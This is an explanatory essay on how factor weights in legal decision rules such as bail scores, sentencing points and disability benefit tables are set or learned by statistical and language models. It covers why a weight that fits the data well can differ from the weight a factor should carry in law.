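# Human validation and accountability for machine-learned weights in legal decision rules

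## Legal factors and the weights they carry

Many legal decisions rest on several facts at once. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial looks at the charge, the criminal record and any missed court dates; an official deciding a disability claim looks at what the claimant can do without help. Legislatures and expert commissions have set the weight of each fact in advance, in statutes and tables, and judges have set it case by case. Developers now also derive some weights by fitting statistical models to records of past cases, which produces a number for each fact. In the United States, nearly every state and the federal system have adopted some form of risk assessment in criminal justice, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide from the news site The Appeal. No legislature has approved a weight produced this way unless it adopts the weight afterwards, so people have to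 check that the weight is fit for use, and somebody has to answer for it if it is wrong.

A *factor* is a fact that a legal decision-maker must or may take into account, such as a prior conviction. This definition is slightly narrower than the one in Rempell's *Factors* (2022), which uses the word "consideration" and so also covers matters of judgment such as the public interest. A factor's *weight* is how much it counts towards the result. In a formula, the weight is the number attached to the factor. A *learned weight* is one that a fitting procedure calculates from data, rather than one a person chooses.

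### An invented bail example

Suppose a county scores every arrested person on three yes-or-no factors.

| Factor | Weight | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 3 | yes | no |
| Already has a charge pending | 2 | no | yes |
| Is under 23 | 1 | no | yes |
| Score | | 3 | 3 |

The *score* is the sum of the weights of the factors that are present. In symbols, it is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where each w is a weight and each x is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. A *cut-off* is the score at which a case moves from one category to the next. This county sets the cut-off for medium risk at 3 points and for high risk at 5. Low-risk defendants go home, medium-risk defendants go home but report to an officer every week, and high-risk defendants wait in jail for a hearing.

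Ana and Ben are both in the medium category, but for different reasons. On these weights, one missed court date counts as much as youth and a pending charge together. If the county cuts the weight of a missed date from 3 to 2, Ana drops to low risk and Ben stays at medium. If it instead raises the first cut-off from 3 to 4, both go home without conditions. Doubling every weight and both cut-offs wouldn't change anyone's category, because the category depends on the size of the weights relative to one another and to the cut-offs.

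### Rules, points tables and open tests

Real legal provisions vary in how much of this arithmetic they show. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, divides them into binary and scalar provisions. A binary provision is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions. Under a scalar provision, the decision-maker judges how far each factor is present and then considers the factors in relation to one another.

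The speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a fixed rule and belongs to the binary family. It gives all the weight to the speedometer reading and none to the empty road or the driver's good reasons. A rule with several conditions works the same way. The federal rule on delivering court papers allows anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to the case to deliver them. This is equivalent to a table with one point for each condition and a cut-off of two, so being older than 18 doesn't make up for being a party.

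In a points table, the weights are explicit. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), the part of the federal sentencing guidelines that covers criminal history, adds 3 points for each prior prison sentence of more than thirteen months, 2 for a shorter one of at least sixty days, and 1 for any other sentence that counts, with a maximum of 4 points from the one-point sentences. The total places the defendant in one of six categories. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Criminal History* (2026), the category and the level of the current offence together determine an advisory sentencing range, which the judge does not have to follow.

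Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, has a table of the same kind. De Montfort University's *Personal Independence Payment (PIP)* (2019) reproduces it for claimants. A person who needs an aid to cook a simple meal gets 2 points, one who needs supervision or assistance gets 4, and one who cannot prepare and cook food at all gets 8. Northern Ireland's Department for Communities gives the cut-offs as 8 points for the standard rate and 12 for the enhanced rate. A claimant who cannot cook at all therefore qualifies for the standard rate on that activity alone, while one who needs an aid must get 6 more points from other activities.

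An open multi-factor test names the factors to consider but assigns them no weights. In the federal bail statute, for example, the list that the Second Circuit quoted in *United States v. English* (2011) includes the weight of the evidence, the danger that release would pose to others, and the person's history and characteristics, such as family ties, employment, drug use and past court appearances. The judge must consider the statutory factors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 26. Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, but the list attaches no weight to any of them. Such provisions are common. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation reports that a search of the United States Code for the word "factors" close to "consider" returned 786 results. The article also points out that listing factors does not imply that they count equally.

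Courts write multi-factor tests themselves. In *United States v. Comstock*, a leading case on the powers of Congress, Justice Breyer relied on five factors without giving their weights. Dorf on Law's *Balancing and Deference* (2022) argues that this makes the decision hard to apply to other cases, since a later court cannot tell whether all five factors are necessary, whether any one is sufficient, or what to do when they conflict. The article acknowledges that judges often choose such tests because the judgment is complex and depends on context.

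Daily Journal's *Apples, Oranges and Aardvarks* argues that an open test must have something like weights, even if nobody has stated any. Appellate judges are supposed to uphold a trial judge's discretionary decision within certain limits, even where they would have decided otherwise, so two opposite results can both be lawful on the same facts. The listed factors alone therefore cannot determine the result, and something else must. A natural candidate is the importance that each judge gives to each factor.

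A factor can carry an unstated weight even if judges do no sums and have no number in mind. It has such a weight if changing it, with the other factors held fixed, would change the outcome in some cases and not in others. This is consistent with Clermont's view that people find facts largely by intuition and without numbers.

Clermont's main example is the preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until judgment. A court deciding whether to grant one usually considers four factors: irreparable harm to the plaintiff, the balance of harm between the parties, the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, and the public interest. Some courts require the plaintiff to prove all four, while others use a sliding scale, on which a stronger case on the merits makes up for a weaker showing on harm. If a plaintiff is almost certain to win the case but faces harm that barely matches the defendant's,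 the first kind of court can deny the injunction and the second can grant it, using the same factors and evidence. A single fixed weight for each factor, as in the bail example, cannot express the sliding scale, because the importance of one factor depends on the level of another.

### Where a weight comes from

A lawmaker or an expert body may choose a factor's weight, as the Sentencing Commission did for criminal history. Research had shown that age and drug abuse correlate highly with reoffending, but the Commission left both out of the points "for policy reasons", according to its commentary. In doing so, it deliberately gave each a weight of zero.

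When the law does not set a factor's weight, the decision-maker may set it while deciding the case. American copyright law requires courts to consider four factors in fair use cases but does not rank them. The Yale Journal on Regulation article notes that courts nonetheless routinely treat the fourth as the most important. The article treats weighting as a substantive legal decision, which ordinarily belongs to the legislature or its delegate unless adjudicators work it out case by case. On that view, whoever sets the weights is partly making law, even if the work looks clerical.

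The newest source of weights is a model, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool that the Arnold Foundation created, is among the better documented cases. Its developers had about 750,000 usable records, according to *Pretrial Readiness* by APPR, an organisation that promotes the tool. They kept the nine factors that best predicted what released defendants did. They then ran a logistic regression, a standard method for relating facts to a yes-or-no outcome, and converted the results into points. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) quotes the researcher Dr. Lowenkamp as saying that the team rounded the figures to make scoring easier and the tool more general.

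A learned weight is specific to a *target*, the outcome that the model's developers fitted it to predict. The PSA has three targets: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists different factors for each. Age at arrest counts towards the score for a new arrest but not the score for missing court, so it makes little sense to ask how much age weighs without specifying the target.

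The three sources mix in practice. The PSA's points come from data, but people chose the targets and did the rounding. They also kept race, ethnicity and geography out of the formula, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) notes. Each local court system then has to write its own policy matching scores to release conditions. The Sentencing Commission describes its chosen factors as consistent with research on reoffending. It is useful to classify weights by who or what set the number, which makes the PSA's weights learned and the Commission's chosen. The two also treat age in opposite ways, an early sign that how strongly a factor predicts can differ from how much it should count in law.

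### What people do with a learned weight

Some researchers only want to describe past decisions. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues tried to predict, from the factors in 173 American opinions, whether each court found that police had reasonable suspicion to detain a motorist for drug trafficking. Their best model, which used factors an expert had marked by hand, scored 0.66 on a measure where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Other scholars have fitted models to past cases to find out which factors of a legal test matter most to courts. Weights from such work are evidence of what courts did. If the courts in the sample gave too much weight to a driver's nervousness, an accurate model will reproduce the mistake, but this harms motorists only if someone uses the model for new cases.

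Advising an official is different because a live decision follows. The PSA is advisory in this sense. A judge considers the scores along with other information and remains free to decide otherwise; APPR states that the tool "does not replace judicial discretion". The formula does not include how much weight the judge gives the score.

A learned weight fixes the result when the law attaches a consequence to the score and leaves nobody free to depart from it. PIP's points work in nearly this way, although people chose them. An assessor has to judge which description fits the claimant, and the total then determines the rate. If the points were learned instead, the model would settle the claim. Kentucky attached a weaker consequence to the score. When it introduced the PSA in 2013, a statute created a presumption that low- and moderate-risk defendants would be released without having to pay.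 The Appeal reports that 63 per cent of low-risk defendants received some form of release without payment just after the change. The presumption therefore influenced judges considerably, but many low-risk defendants still did not get the release it favoured.

### Where these weights matter, and what to ask of them

Four settings supply most of the evidence. In sentencing, judges see scores as well as points tables. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentence that followed a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker had not fully disclosed its methods. Probation services use scores when they advise courts and plan supervision, as the Dutch service did from 2018 with a tool called OxRec. Parole boards see scores when they consider prison release, and the First Step Act, a federal statute, ordered a new risk assessment for people in federal prisons. Disability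 benefit decisions concern need and money and, unlike decisions in the other three settings, involve no forecast of crime. The table for Personal Independence Payment (PIP) may change, because the final report of an official review called for an overhaul of the benefit on 24 November 2026 (Department for Work and Pensions, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026).

Ana's case raises four questions for anyone who relies on a learned weight. The first is whether the weight is right. The 3 for a missed court date could be a copying error, a sound estimate for some other county's defendants, or a good prediction that counts for more than the bail statute permits. The second is whether a person can correct it. A judge can release Ana without conditions, but the next defendant with a missed date still starts at 3. The third is who is accountable for it, when the developer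 calculated the number, the county bought the tool and the judge signed the order. The fourth is whether it has become law. If the county's judges follow the score nearly every time, the 3 governs defendants there much as a statute would, even if no one with the power to make law adopted it.

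## How a model learns weights

Whether Ana's 3 points for a missed court date are right depends partly on where the 3 came from. When a model supplies the number, people make choices both before and after the calculation. Lehr and Ohm (2017), in *Playing with the Data*, divide machine learning into eight steps, seven of which come before the model is used on a live case. They complain that lawyers had written almost entirely about the eighth. They also want legal writers to make programmers and statisticians the subjects of their sentences, to show that they see machine learning as a human process. For a points table, the five most important steps are choosing the target, coding the factors, fitting the model, rounding the weights and setting the cut-offs.

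### Choosing the target

A developer usually starts with an aim that nobody has measured and has to choose something countable to represent it. Lehr and Ohm imagine a prison warden who wants fewer fights and decides to predict which new inmates are likely to be violent, so that staff can watch them. The warden could count whether an inmate is in a violent altercation in the first year, how many there are over the whole sentence, or the average per year. This choice affects the weights because an inmate serving ten years has more time to get into fights than one serving a single year. A model predicting the total would therefore put weight on sentence length, and most of that weight would disappear if the model predicted the yearly average instead. Analysts choose a target based on what they know about prisons, what their method can handle and what is cheap to measure. A target chosen because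 it is cheap to measure is more likely to miss the aim.

In legal work, the main choice of target is between past decisions and later events. If the model learns to predict whether judges detained similar defendants, the weight of a pending charge measures how strongly such charges were associated with detention. If it learns to predict whether released defendants missed court, the weight measures their association with missing court.

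A model's weights can differ depending on whether it is fitted to past decisions or to outcomes. In New York bail cases, judges could consider only the risk of flight, according to Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), but many also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model had the same information as the judges and predicted the risk of flight much better. Using it in place of judges could have cut jailing by 41.9 per cent with no rise in crime. A model fitted to those judges' decisions would have learned the extra weight they gave to seriousness, while one fitted to missed hearings would give seriousness weight only so far as it predicts a missed hearing.

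Both kinds of target have flaws. A detained defendant cannot miss court, so records of later events contain no outcome for the people judges thought riskiest. Records of decisions cover everyone, but they include the judges' mistakes.

### Coding the factors

Legal factors are written in words, so someone has to convert them into numbers before a model can learn their weights. For missed court dates, that means deciding whether to count a hearing missed because of a hospital stay, and how many years back to look. Age could be entered as a number of years or as a yes-or-no entry for "under 23". With the yes-or-no entry, a 22-year-old defendant gets the full weight and a 23-year-old gets none, and fitting the model cannot make that change more gradual.

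Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, measured how much such definitions matter. Law students and language models coded the facts of 200 Slovak drink-driving offences. Under the first set of instructions, two students working separately agreed about the driver's licence status in 18 per cent of cases. Under a revised set, they agreed in 74 per cent, and the share of values that the models extracted correctly rose from 52 to 70 per cent. The students were also more practised by then, which may explain some of their improvement.

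The same experiment shows that a model's answers can be consistent without being accurate. On why the police had stopped the driver, two runs of one language model agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the reference answers was only 0.12. Coding errors like these affect the weights. If clerks overlook half of all missed court dates at random, many people who missed court are recorded in the "no" group, so the two groups look more alike than they are and the fitted weight usually shrinks.

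### Fitting the model

Suppose the county's analysts take records of released defendants, choose missing court as the target, and fit a logistic regression with three factors. The figures here are invented:

z = −1.5 + 0.8 × (prior missed date) + 0.6 × (under 23) − 0.5 × (employed)

Each bracketed term is 1 or 0, as in the county's points table. The constant, −1.5, is the value of z for a person with none of the three factors. The analysts convert z into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^−z), which always lies between 0 and 1.

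A young, unemployed person with a missed date has z = −1.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.1, a probability of 47.5 per cent. If the same person has a job, z falls to −0.6 and the probability to 35.4 per cent, a drop of about 12 percentage points. For someone of 30 with no missed date, a job also lowers z by 0.5, but the probability drops by only about 6 points, from 18.2 to 11.9 per cent. The effect on the odds is constant. A job multiplies them by 0.61 in both cases, and a missed date multiplies them by 2.2.

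The computer finds the four numbers by trial and adjustment. For each set it tries, it calculates the probability that the formula gives to what each past defendant did, and multiplies these probabilities together. It then changes the numbers until no further change makes the product larger. Lehr and Ohm call the quantity to be maximized or minimized the objective function. People choose this function, and they can make some errors count more than others. If the analysts treat failing to predict a missed hearing as worse than a false alarm, they will get different weights from the same records.

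### Rounding the weights and setting the cut-offs

Developers often round fitted weights to points, as the PSA's team did. If the county divides each weight by 0.5, it gets 1.6, 1.2 and −1, which round to 2, 1 and −1. A missed date then counts twice as much as youth, up from 1.33 times as much in the fitted model. Dividing by 0.1 instead would give 8, 6 and −5, which keep the ratio exactly but make the sums harder. The county can leave out the constant, which is the same for everyone, by adjusting the cut-offs to account for it.

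| Prior missed date | Under 23 | Employed | Fitted probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 11.9% | −1 |
| no | no | no | 18.2% | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 19.8% | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 23.1% | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 28.9% | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 33.2% | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 35.4% | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 47.5% | 3 |

In this example, rounding never ranks a lower-risk person above a higher-risk one, but it does create ties. The two kinds of defendant with 1 point differ in risk by almost 6 percentage points.

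The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which cannot be learned from the records. Suppose the county can order a defendant to report weekly and, for simplicity, that reporting always prevents a missed hearing. Let p be the probability that the defendant would miss a hearing without the order. If officials think a missed hearing is three times as bad as a needless order, they should order reporting when 3p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 25 per cent. If they think it is only twice as bad, the cut-off rises to about 33 per cent.

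The points table cannot carry out the 25 per cent policy. It gives 1 point both to the older, employed defendant with a missed date, at 23.1 per cent, and to the young, unemployed defendant without one, at 28.9 per cent. A cut-off of 1 needlessly puts the first defendant under an order, while a cut-off of 2 leaves the second without one. The rounding and the cut-off together cause the harm, so someone who checked only the fitted weights would not find it.

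### Why factors share weight

A fitted weight measures how strongly a factor is associated with the target given the other factors in the model, so it can change when those other factors change. Suppose the county adds a column for whether a judge has ever issued a warrant against the defendant for missing court. If everyone with a missed date also had a warrant, the two columns would be identical, and the county could not tell from the records how to divide the 0.8 between them. Weights of 0.8 and 0, or 0.4 and 0.4, would give the same predictions. Real factors seldom match perfectly, but when they nearly do, the split depends on the few people who have one without the other, and a new batch of records can change it a lot. A small weight for the warrant would not then mean that warrants are unimportant.

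For the same reason, analysts cannot safely delete one factor and keep the other weights. Suppose the county decides that employment should not count, and that 70 per cent of defendants aged 23 or over have jobs but only 30 per cent of younger ones do, whether or not they have missed court before. Among older defendants with no missed court date, the risk of missing court is 11.9 per cent for those with jobs and 18.2 per cent for those without, so about 13.8 per cent of the whole group will miss court. If the analysts only remove the −0.5 weight for employment, the formula gives all of them a risk of 18.2 per cent.

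Refitting corrects this. The constant falls to about −1.83, the weight on the missed date stays close to 0.8, and the weight on youth rises from 0.6 to about 0.79, because youth now accounts for some of what employment used to account for. With the same rounding, youth goes from 1 point to 2. If the law had forbidden the county to count employment, youth would have become a proxy, a permitted factor that partly stands in for a forbidden one.

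### Weights learned from judgments in Taiwan

A model can learn its weights from judges' own decisions, as in a firearms study from Taiwan. 連, 林 and 王 (2026), in *使用統計分析與機器學習推動法事實研究* (in English, *Advancing Empirical Legal Research with Statistical Analysis and Machine Learning*), analysed 1,341 final judgments from 2018 to 2020 under four provisions of the law on guns, ammunition and knives. They predicted sentence length with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The predictions differed from the actual sentences by 4.42 months on average.

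Recidivism was common among the defendants but barely affected the sentence. Extenuating circumstances, voluntary surrender and the defendant's attitude after the offence had strong effects. 連 and colleagues interpreted this as a general tendency towards leniency. They also found that Judicial Yuan Interpretation No. 775, a ruling on the recidivism provisions, had made little difference in practice.

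The small error needs careful interpretation because sentences clustered around or below the statutory minimum, so simply guessing the minimum would often have come close. A points table built from these judgments would give recidivism almost no points, whether or not the statute requires this.

### Language models: no weight to read

Nobody can look up a factor's weight in a language model as they can in the county's table. Even a small language model contains billions of learned numbers, but they serve to predict text, and no single one is the weight of a prior conviction. In *Engineering the Law-Machine Learning Translation Problem*, Hanson, Lewkowicz and Verboven (2025) explain that a reviewer checking software against the law can read ordinary code line by line, but has to judge a machine-learning model indirectly, by measuring what it does, because its behaviour lies in its learned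 parameters.

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed short invented stories about trade secrets. Simple classifiers trained on that activity identified almost perfectly whether each of 26 standard trade-secret factors was present. A classifier that used only words and word pairs was also almost perfect, so the signal may be largely vocabulary. In the smallest model, one internal feature was the best sign both that a product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had reverse-engineered it, although experts treat these as separate factors. Detecting a factor does not show how much weight the model gives it. To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers would have to suppress or amplify it, which Zhang and Ashley leave to future work.

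The alternative is to work from outside: change one fact, keep everything else the same, and see how often the result changes. This gives an inferred weight. Posner and Saran did it with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The task was an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. Half the participants received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction and half received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions to OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times. Their regression yields these changes, in percentage points, in the chance of upholding the conviction:

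| Fact changed | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours reversal, not upholding | +15 | −32 | −22 |
| Defendant is unsympathetic, not sympathetic | +35 | +1 | −6 |

GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, which is legally relevant, and the −6 effect of sympathy on them is too small to distinguish from zero. The +15 effect of precedent on the judges' decisions is in the wrong direction, but it could easily be chance because there were only 31 judges.

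These inferred weights describe a model with a particular prompt and settings, and changing the prompt or settings can easily change them. When the prompt told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that the model should take it into account, sympathy still had no measurable effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared. When the prompt asked for a legal scholar's opinion of the ruling, precedent had a larger effect than before and sympathy began to have one. GPT-4.1's decisions followed the precedent at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 1.0, but tended to go against it at 0.7.

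Several newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o did not because it received summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful, because they report that the sympathetic details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

In a second experiment, on a more ordinary dispute, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, asked GPT-5 which state's law should set the damages for a car accident, a question that 61 federal judges had answered earlier. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place of the accident. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 therefore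 gave the place of the accident full weight in Wyoming and no weight in South Dakota, and it gave sympathy no weight in either state.

Averages can hide this kind of pattern. GPT-4.1 chose the parties' home state in every run, so it always gave the designers' answer in South Dakota and never in Wyoming. Overall, it gave the designers' answer half the time, which looks like guessing.

The judges may also have weighed the fairness of a damages cap, a factor that the designers had not set out to test. Kansas capped the injured woman's damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would have let her recover the full $750,000. The judges chose Kansas law in 31 per cent of cases, although the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges thought the cap unjust. Researchers can easily overlook such a factor if they vary only the facts on a list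 that omits it.

Language models fill gaps in a story from patterns in their training text, so changing a person from a paramedic to a drug dealer may change the model's other assumptions, even if the rest of the text stays the same. Posner and Saran tested for this by telling GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and directing it to consider sympathy, but the results did not change.

The method also works on models fitted to court records. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) describes a model trained on 2,533 criminal cases from an American city to predict what would happen at the next hearing. When the researchers altered one attribute at a time, the number of prior cases affected the predictions most, and race affected them less. This does not show that race has little influence in those courts, because if race is correlated with prior cases or charges, the model's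 weights on those factors may include some of its effect.

Other researchers decide in advance which changes ought to matter. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) separates changes that should not affect a result, such as the defendant's demographics or a paraphrase of the facts, from those that can legitimately affect it, such as surrender or recidivism. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) starts from real judicial documents, rewrites the sentence that states a fact, and submits each version in a separate query so that the model cannot compare them. Results differ widely between models. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which simulated jurors, remorse lowered severity with DeepSeek-V4 and Gemini, tended to raise it with Grok, and had no clear effect with half of the models.

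Stated reasons are poor evidence of how much weight each factor had in a decision. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, though it apparently affected their votes. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) looks for the same mismatch in language models by keeping the facts the same and changing the legal authority. A model answers once under the human-rights article on private and family life and once under the article on torture. If the correct answers differ but the model gives the same verdict both times, the authority had no weight in that case, even if the model's reasoning cites it.

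### Finding factors in case texts

All of these methods start from a list of factors, and researchers now use language models to draft one. Gray and colleagues, who used an expert's list to predict drug-stop rulings, also tried to produce a list from scratch. They gave language models 50 opinions in batches of ten and asked for the factors that supported each court's conclusion. A person then merged the duplicates and sharpened the definitions, and language models did the same separately. The person had read only three of the cases and did not know the expert's list. Predictions based on the person's version scored between 0.30 and 0.56, compared with 0.66 for the expert's list. Those based on the models' versions scored at most 0.36.

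Every list, including the person's, wrongly counted the officer's training and experience as a factor. Opinions in drug cases mention it constantly, but it bears on whether to believe the officer and cannot count against the driver. A fitting procedure would still give it a weight, as it would any other factor.

Frequency can also make a relevant fact look unimportant. Knap and colleagues found an attempted bribe in only one of their 200 drink-driving cases, and a filter for common facts would have removed it. The number of candidate attributes also depends on how often the language model proposes new ones. It produced 39 when it proposed them after every 100 cases, and 30 when it proposed them after 200 cases. *Argumentation and Judgement Factors* (Ali, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) draws up similar lists in a similar way for vehicle and life insurance disputes.

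One of the models in the drug-stop study produced a factor the experts had not listed, "use of disguise or deception". Gray and colleagues traced it to a Pennsylvania case in which a driver had two boxes in Christmas paper on the back seat. A state trooper had testified that smugglers wrap drugs this way around the holidays to blend in. This could be a new factor, a form of the suspicious luggage already on the experts' list, or a detail of one case. To find out, somebody has to read the other opinions and see whether judges have relied on it again.

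## Statistical weight and legal weight

A fitted weight is a *statistical weight*, a measure of how strongly a factor is associated with the target, given the other factors in the model. A factor's *legal weight* is how much it should count according to statute, precedent or the purpose of the rule. In the county's bail formula, the statistical weight of a missed court date is 0.8. Its legal weight depends on the bail statute's provisions and purpose, which are not in the county's records.

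Statistical weight and legal weight are easy to confuse when a factor affects both in the same direction. A long criminal record makes a further offence more likely, and many sentencing judges also think it makes the offender more blameworthy, so a tool that adds points for it will rarely surprise them. Youth is a harder case because it tends to raise predicted reoffending but reduce blame.

### Youth as mitigation and as risk

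American courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, and in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) it banned mandatory life sentences without parole for the same group. The Court reasoned that juveniles are less culpable than adults and more likely to reform. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that this reasoning still applies after someone turns 18. Some states have leniency provisions for offenders up to 21 or 25.

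The traits that reduce a young person's blame also raise the risk of reoffending. Young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily influenced by their peers, and they have less to lose. These traits give a judge a reason to shorten the sentence if the aim is to punish in proportion to blame, but to lengthen it if the aim is to prevent crime by keeping people locked up through the years when they are most likely to offend. Many sentencing systems pursue both aims.

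Past sentencing decisions do not resolve the conflict. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review by Wu and Spohn of about 60 studies of age and sentence length. Younger offenders received longer sentences in 57 per cent of the studies, older offenders did in 40 per cent, and the rest found no relationship. Federal courts were more likely than state courts to treat youth as mitigating, though this difference was less evident in studies with better controls. A model could therefore give youth a positive or a negative weight, depending on whose sentences it was fitted to.

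Stevenson and Slobogin accept that a judge might count youth as raising risk and lowering blame in the same case. They argue that youth can never raise blame, since nobody chooses to be young. They compare this with *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977), in which a trial judge accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness was mitigating but still imposed a death sentence, partly because the murder was gruesome. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was a result of the illness, which meant the trial judge had counted the illness both for and against the defendant.

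### How much of a COMPAS score comes from age

COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, includes a score for the risk of violent reoffending. Its maker lists the inputs as age at assessment, age at first adjudication, and scales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education, but does not publish their weights. Stevenson and Slobogin tried to recover some of this information from 4,020 cases in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores in pretrial decisions in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the scores through a public records request, and Stevenson and Slobogin added state prison records.

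They fitted regressions with the COMPAS score itself as the target, so their results describe the tool and not who reoffends. For each combination of seven factors (age, current charge, juvenile record, number of prior arrests, prior imprisonment, race and gender), they calculated the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in scores that the factors account for, corrected for the number of variables. They entered each year of age as a separate yes-or-no variable to avoid assuming that risk falls in a straight line with age.

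| Factors in the regression | Share of variation in the violence score |
|---|---|
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Current charge and criminal history | about 20% |
| Age | 57% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven | 72% |

When age was removed from the full set, the explained share of the variation fell by 48 percentage points, so the other six factors together explain only about 24 per cent. Removing any other single factor lowered the share by 5 points or less. Age mattered less to the separate COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind, where it explained 27 per cent of the variation alone and added 23 points to the share explained by the other factors.

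Some of the share attributed to age may belong to inputs missing from the data, such as employment. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. That is a good answer for a judge reading the score, but someone trying to correct the formula would need to know which entry to change.

The 57 per cent also describes variation across a group of defendants, so it does not mean that age supplies 57 per cent of any one person's score. If everyone in the sample had been 19, age would have explained none of the variation, though it would still have raised every score. Stevenson and Slobogin also report that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds on average. That ratio means little because the original scores were mostly negative and the researchers added 5 to each to make them positive. Adding 10 would have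 given a smaller ratio. The steep fall in scores between 18 and 30 does not depend on this choice.

If a tool's points table is public, its weights can be read directly. Stevenson and Slobogin compared the points added for being 18 rather than 50, all else equal, with the points added for a criminal record. On Virginia's sentencing worksheets for fraud and larceny, being 18 adds 21 points and three adult felony convictions add 15. For drug offences, the figures are 8 and 5. The PSA, the bail tool, adds 2 points for youth and 2 for three or more violent convictions.

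They worry about how a judge will interpret the total. In their example, James is 18, is charged with marijuana possession, has a similar charge pending and once missed court. Carl is 40, is charged with aggravated assault, has served two years in prison and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could well get the same COMPAS violence score, and that score might be an accurate forecast. But a judge may read "high risk of violence" as a statement about character, and would then be condemning James largely for being 18.

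Stevenson and Slobogin propose that every score come with its three most influential factors, and that simpler tools show the points for each. A judge could then see that youth had raised James's score, but the points would not help the judge decide how much leniency his youth deserves.

### Can a good fit establish legal weight?

The youth example supports a general argument:

1. The law gives a factor its role for a reason.
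2. A fitted weight measures the factor's association with a target in a sample.
3. That association can differ from the factor's legal weight in size and even in sign.

If all three are true, a good fit does not by itself show how much a factor should count in law. Even when the statistical and legal weights agree, somebody needs a legal reason to think so.

The claim that the law gives factors their roles for a reason is clearest where a court has explained its reasoning, as in *Roper*. It is less obvious for the federal bail statute, which lists family ties and employment without explaining what each is for, and such lists can result from compromise. But a judge who has to weigh an unexplained factor will usually look to the statute's purpose for a reason.

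A law may also have more than one reason to consider a factor. If a sentencing law aims at both deserved punishment and public safety, youth can support a lighter sentence under the first aim and a heavier one under the second, so its overall legal weight depends on how the law ranks the aims. Courts sometimes prevent this conflict with a flat rule. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, partly out of concern that jurors might treat the disability as a sign of future danger.

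The claim about fitted weights follows from how fitting works, since the computer uses only the recorded factors and outcomes. The claim also holds for statistical methods that estimate causes as well as associations. If such a method showed that youth causes reoffending by making people impulsive, it would give a better estimate of the effect of youth on reoffending, but it would not measure blame. A developer might instead ask a panel of judges how much youth ought to count in a set of test cases, and fit the model to their answers. Those weights would have some legal standing because they were based on the judges' answers.

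The statistical and legal weights of youth differ in sign only where blame matters. Under a law concerned solely with preventing crime, both would be positive. The premise is only that the weights *can* differ, so one kind of sentencing system is enough to prove it. Stevenson and Slobogin name mental illness as another likely case, and addiction, unemployment and poor schooling as possible ones, because tools may count them as risks while a judge may think they reduce blame. Differences in size are easier to find. For example, the U.S. Sentencing Commission deliberately gave age zero weight in the criminal history score.

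Statistical weights can still be useful, and weights that people choose are not necessarily better. A legislature, for example, may misjudge how strongly a missed court date predicts another one.

### When the law asks for a prediction

The argument is weakest where the legal question is a prediction. If a judge may detain defendants only to make sure they return to court, a factor matters legally to the extent that it helps predict whether they will return. Its statistical weight is then directly relevant, and probably better evidence than a judge's impression. New York's bail law came close to this standard by confining judges to the risk of flight.

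Even there, the fit between target and statute needs checking. A model that predicts missed hearings counts a defendant who overslept the same as one who left the country, though only the second has fled. Federal bail law also requires judges to consider danger to others as well as appearance in court. That calls for a second target, and the records do not show how many missed hearings are as bad as one assault.

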